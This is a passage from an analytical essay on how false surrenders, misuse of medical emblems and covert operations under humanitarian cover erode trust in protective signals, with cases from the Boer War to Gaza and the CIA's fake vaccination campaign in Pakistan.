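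British soldiers also continued to risk their lives by trusting white flags. The foragers near Kroonstad walked up to a flagged farmhouse two months after Roberts's threat, and Miers rode out alone eighteen months after it. By the end of April 1901, English reports put the number of Boers held by the British at 18,000. Davitt thought at least 7,000 of them had never been fighters, but thousands of men had still managed to surrender. Conan Doyle, who was unsympathetic to the Boers by then, wrote that their guerrillas "gave quarter and they received it". Some British soldiers may well have shot men who had their hands up and cited treachery as the reason, but Roberts's threat does not seem to have become the army's practice.

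One reason may be that soldiers saw so many genuine surrenders. General Porter, a British officer, thought the Boers had abused the white flag a few times, but asked what large community did not have a few miscreants. Someone with Porter's view believes that few white flags are false, and another story of treachery will change that belief only a little.

Some Boers held a similar grievance against British cavalry. They swore that the Lancers speared wounded men, and some vowed never to give a Lancer the chance to surrender. Once they showed a captured correspondent an officer's body and said Lancers had killed the man as he lay wounded. The correspondent saw bullet wounds, and a Boer doctor agreed with him. The men accepted that they were wrong about this officer but still believed that Lancers speared the wounded.

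### The Goettge patrol

American Marines landed on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, on 7 August 1942. Within days Frank Goettge, the intelligence officer of the 1st Marine Division, had reason to think that some Japanese to the west wanted to give up, because a captured sailor had described hungry men there who might surrender and Marines had reported seeing a white flag. On the night of 12 August Goettge took about 25 men, including a surgeon and an interpreter, along the coast by boat. Japanese troops shot him soon after he landed, and by morning they had killed all but three of the patrol.

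The white flag was probably an ordinary Japanese flag with its red disc hidden in the folds, as can happen on a windless day. The prisoner may have been sincere, but he could not surrender on behalf of men he had left behind. Nothing indicates that the troops who killed the patrol had offered to surrender, or knew that the Americans were expecting them to. If they had not offered and did not know, they lawfully ambushed an enemy landing party at night, and the patrol died because the Americans thought they had seen a surrender signal when nobody had sent one.

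Marines came to tell the story as one of a deliberate lure followed by butchery. The three survivors could describe the fight and the swords, but they could not have known what the Japanese had intended, and there was no one to ask. The battle of the Tenaru on 21 August made the story easier to believe. The division's commander, Alexander Vandegrift, wrote afterward that wounded Japanese waited for men to come and examine them, then blew up themselves and the men with grenades. Feigning helplessness to kill a rescuer is a real abuse, and it endangered every wounded Japanese soldier who did want help.

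The refusal of many American troops in the Pacific to take prisoners is well documented, but how much the Goettge patrol contributed to it is less certain. The historian John Dower, in *War Without Mercy* (1986), places tales of Japanese treachery within a war in which reports of atrocity fed each side's racial contempt for the other. A Marine who already thought of the Japanese as vermin needed little persuading that their surrenders were tricks. Ulrich Straus, in *The Anguish of Surrender* (2003), emphasizes Japanese training, which taught soldiers that capture disgraced them and their families. He also describes senior American officers who shared the infantrymen's fear and made it close to policy, opposing the taking of prisoners because it exposed their own men to needless risk.

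Niall Ferguson's *Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing in the Age of Total War* (2004) argues that many Japanese soldiers kept fighting mainly because they expected the Americans to kill them if they surrendered. By this account, killing prisoners discourages genuine surrenders, so a larger share of the remaining surrenders are false. The cycle could start with a false surrender, a rumour of one, or hatred alone.

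The patrol is also a poor test of cause and effect because it came five days after the landing, and these Marines had no earlier record of accepting Japanese surrenders to compare with their later conduct. Veterans who said the patrol taught them to take no prisoners may be right about themselves, but they were explaining their conduct after years of war, and it is easier to give betrayal as a reason than race hatred.

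Ferguson's figures suggest that the pattern could change during the war. In late 1944 the Americans were taking about one Japanese prisoner for every hundred dead. Commanders wanted prisoners for intelligence, so they pressed their men to spare them and encouraged Japanese soldiers to surrender. By July 1945 the ratio was about one to seven. The orders explain only part of the change, since Japan was losing by then and its soldiers had more reason to give up. Still, American soldiers who had heard stories about treachery for three years proved willing to take more prisoners.

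### Goose Green

On 28 May 1982, during the Falklands War, a British parachute battalion was fighting Argentine troops around the settlement of Goose Green. Lieutenant Jim Barry saw what he took for a white flag and went forward to accept a surrender. Shooting broke out, and the Argentines killed him and two of his men. British newspapers reported the deaths as a white-flag murder, and many of the battalion's soldiers remembered them that way.

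The Argentine officer who met Barry, Juan José Gómez Centurión, later said that he had expected the British to surrender to him, and that he sent Barry back when he learned otherwise. According to several accounts, British machine-gunners some distance away opened fire at about that moment, and the Argentines near Barry fired back. The shooting need not have involved treachery, because each officer thought the other was surrendering and the machine-gunners did not know about the meeting or the truce. Gómez Centurión had his own honour to protect, but his account matches the one Rob D gives of the veld, even though this battlefield was much smaller and the army had radios.

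Some accounts say that anger over Barry's death made the paratroopers attack a nearby schoolhouse more ferociously. This is hard to verify because it concerns motive in the middle of a battle, and the fire that destroyed the building left little evidence. The events of the next morning are clearer. Major Chris Keeble, who had taken over the battalion after its commander's death, sent two Argentine prisoners across the lines to offer terms. The garrison accepted, and about a thousand men surrendered to soldiers who believed that their comrades had died under a white flag the day before.

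The battalion had good reasons to accept. It was tired and outnumbered, and storming the settlement would have endangered more than a hundred islanders whom the Argentines were holding in the community hall. The surrender was also much easier to trust than the one Barry thought he had seen. One white flag could represent the whole garrison because commanders agreed the surrender in advance, told their troops, and had the Argentines parade in the open and lay down their weapons.

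### Iraq in 2003

On 23 March 2003, the fourth day of the American-led invasion of Iraq, Marines suffered heavy casualties in a battle for the bridges at Nasiriyah. That evening Lieutenant General John Abizaid, the deputy commander of the campaign, told reporters that Iraqi troops had shown a white flag and then opened fire, and that others had posed as welcoming civilians. He said American forces would be more cautious as a result. The accusation was reported around the world within hours, when the United States had been urging Iraqi soldiers to surrender en masse.

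Feigned surrenders may well have happened at Nasiriyah. Iraqi irregulars fought there in civilian clothes, and fighters willing to do that might also have been willing to misuse a white flag. But the public heard the accusation long before anyone had established what had happened in the city. A year later, American investigators reported that an American aircraft had attacked a Marine company there on the same day. Eighteen Marines had died in that part of the battle, and the investigators could not determine whether Iraqi or American fire had killed ten of them. These findings do not contradict Abizaid, but they show that an army may know little on the evening of a battle about who killed its men and how.

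Abizaid's announcement and the troops' greater wariness in the following weeks are both documented. Troops kept people who approached them at a distance and had some lift their shirts or undress to show that they carried no explosives. Tracing this wariness to the reported white flags is much harder, because on 29 March a suicide bomber in a taxi killed four American soldiers at a checkpoint near Najaf, and that attack alone would have been reason enough for it. Two days later, soldiers at another checkpoint in the area fired on a vehicle full of civilians and killed several women and children.

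American forces still accepted surrenders under the new precautions and went on to take thousands of prisoners. Making a man stop 50 metres away and take off his coat protects the soldier accepting his surrender but puts the man himself at greater risk. He has to understand instructions shouted in a foreign language and follow them slowly in the open, perhaps in view of his own side, while a frightened soldier decides whether he has moved too fast.

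## Hospitals and ambulances

An army that suspects a hospital is being misused often has days to watch the building or have it searched, while a soldier facing a white flag may have only seconds to decide whether to trust it. Armies and armed groups still attack hospitals and ambulances often, and a common explanation is that misuse has eroded trust in the red cross emblem.

That explanation treats three different situations as one. Guards may stop trusting ambulances because someone has used one as a bomb. A commander may cite misuse, real or invented, to justify an attack. Attackers may also use medics' markings to find and target them. Better proof that an ambulance is genuine would reassure the guards, but it would also help attackers who are looking for ambulances.

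### Ambulance bombs in Afghanistan

On 7 April 2011, Taliban attackers used a clearly marked ambulance in a suicide attack on a police training compound in Kandahar. The attack killed twelve people, according to the ICRC's *Emblem misuse on ambulances in Afghanistan*, and the ICRC publicly condemned it as perfidy. A Taliban spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, then acknowledged that the attack had violated the laws of war and promised an investigation. "This will not happen again," he told the humanitarian news service IRIN (*Taliban rue ambulance attack*, 2011). The Afghanistan Analysts Network called this an extremely rare apology.

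On 27 January 2018 a bomber drove another ambulance into the centre of Kabul. According to a Guardian report archived by News Sniffer, officials said he got through one checkpoint by claiming to be rushing a patient to hospital, then blew himself up when police stopped him at the next. Human Rights Watch's *No Safe Place* (2018) puts the death toll at 103. The Taliban claimed responsibility.

Before the bombing, police in the city had rarely checked ambulances, according to PRI's *Ambulance bomb kills 63, wounds 151* (2018), although a reporter had seen them checking some nearby twenty minutes before the explosion. *Real patient or suicide bomber?* (Barker, 2018) describes how, by the following week, police at a checkpoint waved through a long line of other vehicles but stopped Zemari Khan, an ambulance driver carrying a bleeding patient. An officer made him open the rear door to prove that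 the patient was real. When Khan accidentally rolled half a metre forward, an officer hit his windshield with the butt of a gun. Khan said police had also stopped letting ambulances use one-way roads and VIP lanes.

Kabul provides unusually direct evidence that misuse can destroy trust in a protective signal. Within days of the ambulance bombing, the same police began to treat the same vehicles differently. An officer at one checkpoint said they were looking for explosives under patients, and he had heard of intelligence warnings about a second ambulance bomb. One false ambulance among a great many genuine journeys was enough to change how police treated them all, because missing the next one might mean another hundred deaths.

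Unlike the infantryman at the farmhouse, the police could search an ambulance without shooting anybody. But the searches that followed the bombing also delayed honest users by 10 or 20 minutes. The director of the city's ambulance service accepted that police had to search his vehicles, but warned that delays that long could kill patients. His service had 20 ambulances for 4.5 million people, and it said callouts had fallen by 40% since the bombing. Drivers said many people were taking taxis instead, because taxis now passed the checkpoints more easily.

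Some of that fall may have been due to people staying at home out of fear, since insurgents had killed more than 130 people in Kabul in two weeks. But if patients did move to taxis, the remaining ambulances became more suspect, because any future bomber would be hiding among fewer genuine journeys.

### Soldiers dressed as doctors in Jenin

Early on 30 January 2024, an Israeli team entered Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank, and killed three Palestinian men. Video showed 12 armed people in civilian clothes, several in medical dress, moving through the building with a wheelchair, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Ibn Sina Hospital Raid and International Humanitarian Law* (2024). The dead were Mohammed Jalamneh, a Hamas commander, and two brothers from Islamic Jihad, Basel and Mohammed Al-Ghazzawi.

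The Israeli military accused the men of planning and carrying out attacks from hospitals, and said that Jalamneh had a pistol and was about to attack, according to Egypt Independent (2024). Hamas has denied that its fighters use hospitals this way. If the accusation was true of Jalamneh, both sides misused the same hospital. But Basel Al-Ghazzawi was a patient there. UN experts quoted in Daily Sabah's *Undercover Israeli raid on West Bank hospital may be war crimes* said that killing a defenceless patient is a war crime, whether or not the killers are disguised.

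Whether the disguise was also perfidy is harder to judge, because the hospital's medical director said the three men were asleep when the team shot them. The disguise got the gunmen to the bedside, so it would be a weak defence to argue that the white coats deceived the staff and not the men who died. Several experts consulted for *Israeli Security Forces may have violated international law* (Kaufman, Skinner and Atta, 2024) thought the raid may have been illegal.

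The raid's known effects are on patients and staff. In Medical Aid for Palestinians' *Israeli forces raid hospital in Jenin disguised as civilians and medical personnel* (2024), the hospital's head of surgery said his colleagues were used to soldiers coming in disguised as civilians to detain the injured, but that this time was different. More than two weeks later, Scammell found patients and doctors still afraid (*Fear pervades West Bank hospital after deadly Israeli raid*, 2024). One patient had opened his door during the raid and seen a man he did not recognise as a soldier.

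Patients have to trust strangers in white coats, so this fear is a loss of credibility even though patients are not fighting anyone. The raid also gave Palestinian fighters a reason to suspect the next medical team they meet. Such suspicion would be more dangerous than the patients' fear, but there is no evidence so far that fighters have acted on it.

### Al-Shifa hospital

The Israeli military publicly justified its operations against hospitals in Gaza mainly by arguing that Hamas misused them. On 27 October 2023 its spokesman, Daniel Hagari, used maps and an animation to present al-Shifa, the territory's largest hospital, as Hamas's main headquarters. He said there were command rooms beneath several of the hospital's buildings and tunnels that fighters could enter from inside it. Hamas and the hospital's staff denied these claims. American officials said their own intelligence also pointed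 to a command post there.

Israeli troops surrounded al-Shifa and entered it on 15 November. By then its fuel had run out and several premature babies had died. The soldiers showed reporters rifles, grenades and body armour that they said they had found there. They released security-camera footage of armed men bringing two hostages into the hospital on 7 October, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel. They also uncovered a tunnel beneath the grounds, with a blast door, a kitchen and a bathroom.

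The Washington Post examined this material in December 2023 and found that it fell well short of proving the claim. None of the five buildings Hagari had singled out appeared to connect to the tunnels, the underground rooms showed no immediate sign of military use, and there was no evidence that anyone could reach the tunnels from the wards. In February 2024, the New York Times concluded that Hamas had probably stored weapons at the hospital and used it for cover, and that the tunnel was at least 700 feet long, about twice what the military had shown in public. But it also found that Israel had struggled to prove there was a command centre. American intelligence agencies stood by their assessment that fighters had directed some operations from the complex and had left before the troops arrived, but they did not publish their evidence.

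Hamas had misused al-Shifa before. Amnesty International reported in 2015 that Hamas forces had interrogated and tortured prisoners in a disused clinic on the hospital grounds during the 2014 war. The most reasonable reading of the evidence is that the misuse was real but that the Israeli military greatly overstated it, or at least never proved its most serious allegation.

Even after a warning, the law requires an attacker to weigh the military gain against the harm to patients, so the extent of the misuse matters. A main headquarters would justify much more risk than a few rifles and a tunnel that the fighters had already left. The legal test is what commanders could reasonably have known at the time. The search found less than expected, which does not by itself make the operation unlawful but is a reason to examine the original intelligence closely.

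In its defence, Israel told the hospital to evacuate and then sent soldiers to search it instead of destroying it from the air. But al-Shifa had hundreds of patients, including newborns who depended on incubators, and an evacuation order does little to help doctors who have no safe way to move them. The staff also could not easily correct the alleged misuse if, as they said, they knew of no headquarters there. When troops returned in March 2024, they fought in and around the complex for two weeks. The military said it had killed about 200 fighters and captured about 500 more, which, if correct, suggests armed groups had moved back in. The World Health Organization visited afterwards and described the hospital as an empty shell.

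A clear and specific warning can produce a better result. In March 2011 a new district governor in eastern Afghanistan had no office, so he moved into a clinic with his armed men. On 1 April, IRIN reports, the Taliban threatened to attack the clinic unless the UN and the ICRC got him out. By 10 April provincial officials said that they had ordered him to leave and that the clinic was free of armed men, though Mujahid alleged that the governor was still using it at night. The Taliban were wrong to add that they would not be responsible for any harm to civilians, but they had named the building, the people and the problem, so the officials knew what to fix. The Taliban issued this warning six days before they used the ambulance in Kandahar.

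Evidence that one hospital has been misused reveals little about whether another has. At least 21 hospitals in Gaza were damaged more than once between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's *Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2026). Each operation that caused this damage needed its own evidence and warning. In *A Decade of Failure*, Amon and Haar (2026), who chair the coalition, urge governments to reject claims of a broad licence to attack hospitals. The coalition also reports that Israeli forces themselves turned Gaza's only cancer hospital into a military base before destroying it with explosives in 2025, and used a hospital in Jenin as a barracks.

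Medics are sometimes accused of treating wounded enemies, which is the work the law protects them to do, not misuse. In Ethiopia's Amhara region, most killings of health workers in 2025 followed accusations that they belonged to one of the warring parties or had treated its members.

### The convoy near Rafah

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli troops near Rafah, in southern Gaza, killed 15 emergency and aid workers: eight Red Crescent medics, six civil defence rescuers and a UN employee. They first fired on one ambulance and later on the convoy that came to look for its crew. The coalition reports that rescue teams could not reach the site for days. When they did, they found the vehicles crushed and the bodies, still in uniform, buried in a mass grave.

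The Israeli military first said that the vehicles had approached suspiciously, without headlights or emergency signals. Searchers then found a phone on one medic's body. His video, which the New York Times published on 4 April, shows clearly marked ambulances and a fire engine driving with their headlights and flashing lights on until the shooting starts. The military then admitted that its account was mistaken. Its own inquiry found professional failures, breaches of orders and an incomplete report, and the military dismissed a deputy battalion commander. The military also said that six of the dead belonged to Hamas, but published no evidence for this. Even if this was true, it could not explain the decision to shoot, because soldiers made that decision before anyone had identified the dead.

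There are at least three possible explanations for why the soldiers fired. They may not have recognised the ambulances, since the inquiry noted that flashing lights are harder to see through night-vision equipment. If so, radio signals or lights visible through that equipment might prevent another such attack. Or the soldiers may have seen the ambulances and assumed that Hamas was inside, after hearing for seventeen months that it used ambulances to move fighters. In that case, stories of misuse had made them trust the signal less. Or they may have known that they were firing on rescuers and not cared.

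The video shows what was in front of the soldiers but not what they thought, so it cannot establish which of these is right. It does show that an attacker's first explanation deserves little trust. Without the phone video, outsiders would have had only one surviving medic's word against an official report that the vehicles were unlit.

### Hospital coordinates in Syria

By the last years of the Syrian civil war, many doctors in opposition-held areas no longer expected a red cross or crescent on the roof to protect them. Some worked in basements and caves. The UN's humanitarian office offered them *notification*, also called deconfliction, in which it collected hospitals' coordinates and passed them to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition so that their aircraft could avoid the hospitals. Russia was flying missions in support of the Syrian government, so the hospitals were giving their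 exact locations to a country whose planes they feared.

On 5 and 6 May 2019, bombs hit four hospitals in opposition territory within twelve hours. The New York Times matched recordings of Russian pilots' radio messages with the logs of local plane spotters and concluded that the Russian air force had bombed all four. Later that year the newspaper collected the locations of 182 sites that relief groups had submitted to the UN. Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them since April, all hospitals or clinics. A UN inquiry into a small number of attacks reported in April 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies had very probably carried out several of them, but it did not name Russia.

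Many Syrian doctors concluded that bombers were using the list to find hospitals, and some stopped sharing their coordinates. They may be right, but these figures cannot prove it. Syrian and Russian aircraft had been hitting hospitals for years before most hospitals joined the list, and the Syrian government already knew where many of them were. A fair test would compare attacks on listed hospitals with attacks on similar unlisted ones. Even that could mislead, because the hospitals in most danger had the strongest reason to register.

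Russia denied targeting hospitals and complained that some of the coordinates were false. The newspaper found errors, which relief groups had made and the UN had failed to catch. Such mistakes weaken the list as a signal and give an attacker an excuse, but they cannot explain direct hits on hospitals whose listed coordinates were correct.

Notification did have one advantage over a cross on a roof, which a pilot can say he did not see. A government that has received a hospital's coordinates cannot easily claim that it did not know the hospital was there. Russia withdrew from the arrangement in June 2020.

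### Medics who take off the red cross

Denmark's advice that medics in Afghanistan should not display the emblem departed from strict rules. The Danish Ministry of Defence's *Military Manual* (2016) requires medics to wear the red cross armlet unless a commander at battalion level or higher excuses them. The advice was a response to Taliban attacks that, according to the ministry, were "apparently" aimed directly at medical vehicles and personnel.

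American medics in Afghanistan and Iraq also went unmarked, according to *The Red Cross as a target?*, an article by v. Uslar and van Schewick in a military medical journal. It traces the American practice to Vietnam, where medics wore the cross on their helmets until so many died of shots to the head that people came to see it as a "bullet magnet". The article gives no figures. If the story is true, enemy marksmen may have wanted to kill medics, or they may have shot at the cross simply because red and white stand out on a green helmet.

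V. Uslar and van Schewick argue that the emblem makes tactical sense only when both sides respect the law, and that the Taliban did not feel bound by it. Mujahid's apology in 2011 complicates this, because he publicly accepted the rule, even though his movement later broke it again. The conduct of protected personnel can also give an enemy some reason to doubt the emblem the next time he sees it. The article cites a British report from Helmand province that individual medics had fired hundreds of rounds. Medics may fire to defend themselves and their patients, but they lose their protection if they join the fighting in other ways. In 2012 Danish military prosecutors investigated two chaplains, who have the same protection as medics. One had thrown an explosive charge, and the other had helped lift a crate of heavy machine-gun ammunition onto an armoured vehicle.

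A medic who takes off the cross also affects people who had no say in the decision. Imagine 100 vehicles on a road, of which ten are real ambulances with red crosses, one is an ammunition truck with a false cross and 89 are unmarked military trucks. An enemy who wants to obey the law can spare all ten ambulances by sparing every vehicle with a cross, though this also spares the ammunition truck. Now suppose the crews of six ambulances remove their crosses.

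| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with a cross | 11 | 5 |
| Share of crosses that are false | 9% | 20% |
| Vehicles without a cross | 89 | 95 |
| Ambulances among those without a cross | 0 | 6 |

The enemy is now less likely to trust the crosses on the four ambulances that kept them. It also can't rely as much on the absence of a cross, because a vehicle without one may be an ambulance. Even a careful enemy will hit some of the six unmarked ambulances by mistake, and an enemy who hits one on purpose can claim it was a mistake. Investigators will find it harder to tell deliberate attacks from mistakes.

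The six crews may still be right to remove their crosses. If the enemy is shooting at red crosses, displaying one endangers the crew, and no crew is obliged to remain a target for the sake of the others. But the crews most likely to give up the emblem are those facing the most lawless enemies, and careful enemies elsewhere may hear that medics no longer bother to mark themselves.

### Counting the attacks

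The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's *Care in the Crosshairs* (2026) gives the fullest recent figures. The coalition recorded 2,546 incidents of violence against health care, or obstruction of it, in 33 countries in 2025. Hospitals, clinics, pharmacies, medical warehouses and other health facilities were damaged or destroyed at least 790 times. Attackers killed 455 health workers and kidnapped 218, and authorities or armed groups arrested 263. The coalition had counted 3,623 incidents in 2024, a figure repeated in *Medical Care in the Crosshairs* (2026) by Doctors Without Borders (MSF).

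Most of the fall of 1,077 incidents, about 30%, came from the Palestinian territories, where the count dropped from 1,463 to 625 in a year with two ceasefires in Gaza. Violence against health care rose in 13 countries, so the overall fall does not mean that armies everywhere became more careful. Reporting also got worse because cuts in foreign aid, above all American aid, closed clinics and sent home the staff who used to report attacks. Closures also left fewer working facilities to attack, and by the end of 2025 half of Gaza's 36 hospitals had stopped working.

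The researchers use software to search public reports in English, French and Arabic for incidents, and trained staff decide which to include. They add incidents from aid agencies and local partners. Their count includes threats, looting, violent searches and blocked ambulances as well as bombings. The coalition regards its totals as minimums and warns against simple comparisons between countries, because Ukraine, for example, has many skilled investigators and parts of the Sahel have hardly any.

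The World Health Organization's count of deaths moved in the opposite direction, rising from 944 to 1,981 in 2025. It includes patients as well as staff, and more than four-fifths of the dead were in Sudan. The WHO's system recorded 1,348 attacks that year, according to MSF, far fewer than the coalition did. When researchers compared the two systems' records for 2017 event by event, only 12.9% of the incidents appeared in both, so each must have missed many. A year can therefore look better or worse depending on which system's records are used and whether attacks or deaths are counted.

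These data count attacks, not misuse, so they cannot show that misuse caused the attacks. They also leave out hospitals that were not attacked, some of which fighters may have misused. To test whether misuse leads to attacks, researchers would need dated records of misuse in many places, and would have to check whether attacks on nearby medical facilities that had not been misused became more common afterwards.

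The spread of drones may make it less believable for attackers to claim that they did not see a protective emblem. In 2025 the coalition counted 410 incidents, most of them in Ukraine, in which drone-delivered explosives affected health care, up from 286 the year before. Many of the drones there carry a live camera that guides the operator to the target, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *Health Care Under Attack* (2026). An operator who follows a marked ambulance in daylight can hardly say that he did not notice the cross, though he can still say that he thought soldiers were inside.

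The coalition's figures include some misuse, because it counts an army's takeover of a hospital for military purposes as an attack on health care. It recorded such takeovers in seven countries in 2025. Nearly half of the takeovers were in Myanmar, where the army occupied hospitals that its opponents then attacked and captured. Misuse probably led to the opponents' attacks, but it did not need to weaken their trust in the red cross to do so, because the army's soldiers were in the hospitals.

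## Covert operations under medical, humanitarian or civilian cover

Agents who pose as health workers are often harder to spot than soldiers occupying a hospital, so the public usually learns of the disguise only after the operation is over. By then the agents have left, and real health workers face the suspicion. The best-measured example is the CIA's use of a vaccination campaign as cover in Pakistan. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimates how many children went unvaccinated as a result.

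### A false campaign in one city

In the summer of 2010 the CIA began to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted proof before sending troops into a partner country, so it planned to collect DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them the real purpose. In March 2011, without permission from the health authorities, they began giving children hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of the city. A few weeks later they moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. One nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether anyone obtained DNA. American forces killed bin Laden on 2 May, and the Guardian revealed the scheme on 11 July.

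As far as anyone knows, the vaccine was safe and only its stated purpose was false. But the Pakistani Taliban had been telling people for years that vaccination was a foreign plot to sterilise Muslims, and now they could point to a real foreign plot that had used vaccination as cover. A religious edict of June 2012 warned that "polio agents could also be spies" and named Afridi.

### Comparing children and districts

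Afridi's team worked in one city, but parents all over Pakistan heard about it and had to decide whether to let the next vaccinator in. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann studied those decisions using government household survey records of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They compared children by both date of birth and district, because much else was changing in Pakistan and a simple comparison of vaccination before and after July 2011 would have proved little.

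Most Pakistani children who get a first dose of polio vaccine get it within three months of birth. So the parents of a child born in January 2011 had usually decided whether to vaccinate before the news broke, while the parents of a child born that August decided afterward. The study excluded children born in between. It also ranked districts by their 2008 vote for an alliance of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. The alliance won about 3% of the vote nationally but more than 20% in some districts, where parents were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's messages.

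If vaccination fell by 8 percentage points in districts with strong Islamist support and by 1 point in districts with little, economists using the difference-in-differences method would attribute the extra 7 points to the disclosure and its aftermath. The method assumes that vaccination would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both kinds of district.

In the published article, vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th. This figure compares districts and does not measure how far vaccination fell nationally. If parents everywhere had lost a little trust, this comparison would not have shown it, although rates in the districts with the least Islamist support looked much the same before and after.

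The discussion paper that preceded the article, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), reports the same overall range and breaks the result down by vaccine. The table shows how much further the vaccination rate fell for each additional standard deviation (a measure of how widely the districts differ) of Islamist support. DPT protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

| First dose | Average rate | Additional fall | Fall as a share of the average |
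|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| DPT | 45.3% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | 19% |
| All three | 24.9% | 5.7 points | 23% |

The average rates are low partly because they include only doses that an interviewer could see on a vaccination card. Parents' memories are unreliable, and the scandal might also have changed what they told interviewers.

Vaccination fell more among girls than among boys. The fall for polio was 7.3 points among girls and 4.5 among boys, and for DPT it was 7.0 and 3.9. Measles vaccination also appeared to fall more among girls, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on. A shortage of vaccinators would probably have affected both sexes equally, whereas the rumours were that the vaccines would sterilise girls in particular.

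Distrust also spread to services unrelated to the CIA's campaign. In districts with more Islamist support, parents of sick children became less likely to consult doctors and other formal health workers, and more women gave birth with a traditional attendant. Polio cases also rose there, by about 0.8 per district for each standard deviation increase in support, nearly the average district's total. The polio figures cover only four years and include all of 2011, so they are weaker evidence than the vaccination records.

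### How well the result holds up

Vaccination was not falling faster in the districts with strong Islamist support before the disclosure. Controlling for mothers' education, access to health services, local conflict, and economic conditions (measured by night-time light in satellite images) barely changed the estimates. Parents in those districts also did not become less likely to have a vaccination card, a change that could have created the false appearance of a decline.

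Militants began a campaign of killing vaccinators in July 2012, and fear of them could also have reduced vaccination. The paper's defence is that its sample includes only children born by that month. This works well for polio, but a child born in January 2012 was not due a measles vaccine until October, after the attacks had started. Two other findings reduce this concern. Polio drives did not become rarer in districts with strong Islamist support, and support for Islamist parties predicted the decline much better than the number of clashes involving the Taliban did. The sample also leaves out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the violence was worst.

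The effects of the disclosure are harder to separate from those of the raid that killed bin Laden ten weeks earlier. In May, before they knew about the vaccinators, parents who sympathised with him might already have turned against anything that seemed Western. But anger at the raid would not by itself explain why parents refused vaccines, and did so more often for their daughters.

### The news and the propaganda

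The study cannot show how the news would have affected vaccination without the Taliban. Pakistan's mainstream media covered the scheme widely, so if the facts alone had put parents off, vaccination should have fallen most where people followed and trusted those media. Instead, it fell most where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and word of mouth. The authors consider this only suggestive, because the survey of news habits dates from 2013, after the scandal. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they attribute the decline to the combination of the disclosure and the rumours.

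Their online appendix, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *Supplement to "In Vaccines We Trust?"*, has a model of how the two could combine. Parents vaccinate if they think it more likely than not that vaccines and health workers deserve trust. Bad news multiplies the odds of this by (1 − d)/d, where d is how reliable the parent takes such news to be. A warning from the Taliban multiplies them by

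(1 − qt) / (1 − q(1 − t))

where q is the chance, in the parent's eyes, that the Taliban are honest, and t is how often honest Taliban would be right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mother is 80% sure she can trust the vaccinators, or odds of 4 to 1. If d is 0.7, news of the CIA scheme alone cuts her odds to 1.7, and she still vaccinates. If t is 0.8 and she is 90% sure that the Taliban are honest, their warning alone cuts her odds to 1.4, and she still vaccinates. Together, the news and the warning cut her odds to 0.6, and she refuses. A neighbour with the same starting odds who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the Taliban are honest hears both, ends up with odds of 1.6, and has her child vaccinated. The example shows why it may make no sense to ask how much of the damage came from the CIA and how much from the Taliban.

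The scheme probably also raised parents' estimate of the share of vaccination campaigns that were false, since the Taliban had said that vaccinators were spies and this time were right. Researchers searched for other cases in which the CIA had used health work as cover in Pakistan and found none. The true share of false campaigns was therefore tiny, but parents had no way to measure it.

The damage later lessened, and the gap between districts narrowed among children born after mid-2012. By then, vaccinators were working with local religious leaders and carrying religious texts and videos that endorsed vaccines. This may explain the recovery, though nobody has tested that.

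### Attacks on vaccinators and the CIA's promise

Badizadegan and Thompson (2025), in *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, searched registries and news reports for violence against polio campaigns between 1998 and 2024. They found 362 incidents and 359 deaths in 14 countries. Pakistan had 69% of the deaths and injuries, and its numbers rose substantially after July 2011. Worldwide, the most incidents occurred in 2014 (51) and 2024 (42).

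Militants in Pakistan opposed polio vaccination before the CIA's scheme, although the timing of the rise in attacks fits a backlash against it. According to *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio*, militants banned polio campaigns in north-west Pakistan in 2007 and assassinated a campaign's head that year. Several Nigerian states had stopped vaccinating in 2003 over the same sterilisation rumour. American drone strikes gave Pakistani militants another grievance. The rise in attacks is therefore much weaker evidence about the scheme's effects than the vaccination records are, because no one has compared it with what would have happened without the scheme.

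Suspicion of foreigners has lasted. Interviews with vaccination staff and with parents who had refused the polio vaccine suggested that the main reason for refusal was fear of American and Jewish conspiracies (Khan, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2020, *Developing a three-dimensional narrative to counter polio vaccine refusal in Charsadda*). That fear, too, is older than Afridi's campaign.

In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health asked President Obama to promise that vaccination programmes would not be used as cover again. Sixteen months later, according to Newswise (2014), the White House replied that the CIA would make no operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers, and would not seek or exploit genetic material obtained through them, anywhere in the world. The agency's director, John Brennan, had adopted this policy in August 2013. In a May 2014 email,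 a CIA spokesperson said the agency was publicising the policy to dispel one of the militants' excuses for attacking vaccinators, and added that such attacks had begun years before the bin Laden raid.

The promise binds only the CIA, and it covers vaccination but not, say, dental clinics or food programmes. A later director could drop it without telling anyone. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print for H.R. 4681*, proposed by Minnesota congresswoman McCollum, would have forbidden every American agency to gather foreign intelligence through health or humanitarian work abroad. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists a similar bill, the Global Health Worker Protection Act of 2014, as dead.

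Pakistani parents would find even a perfect ban on using vaccination drives for spying hard to believe, because they cannot check what the CIA does. A ban may matter more to the militants. In April 2013 the Pakistani Taliban said they would leave polio drives alone if nobody used them for spying and the vaccine met Islamic rules. They may not have meant it, since the violence continued, but a public American promise at least made it harder for them to use spying as an excuse.

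### The Colombian hostage rescue

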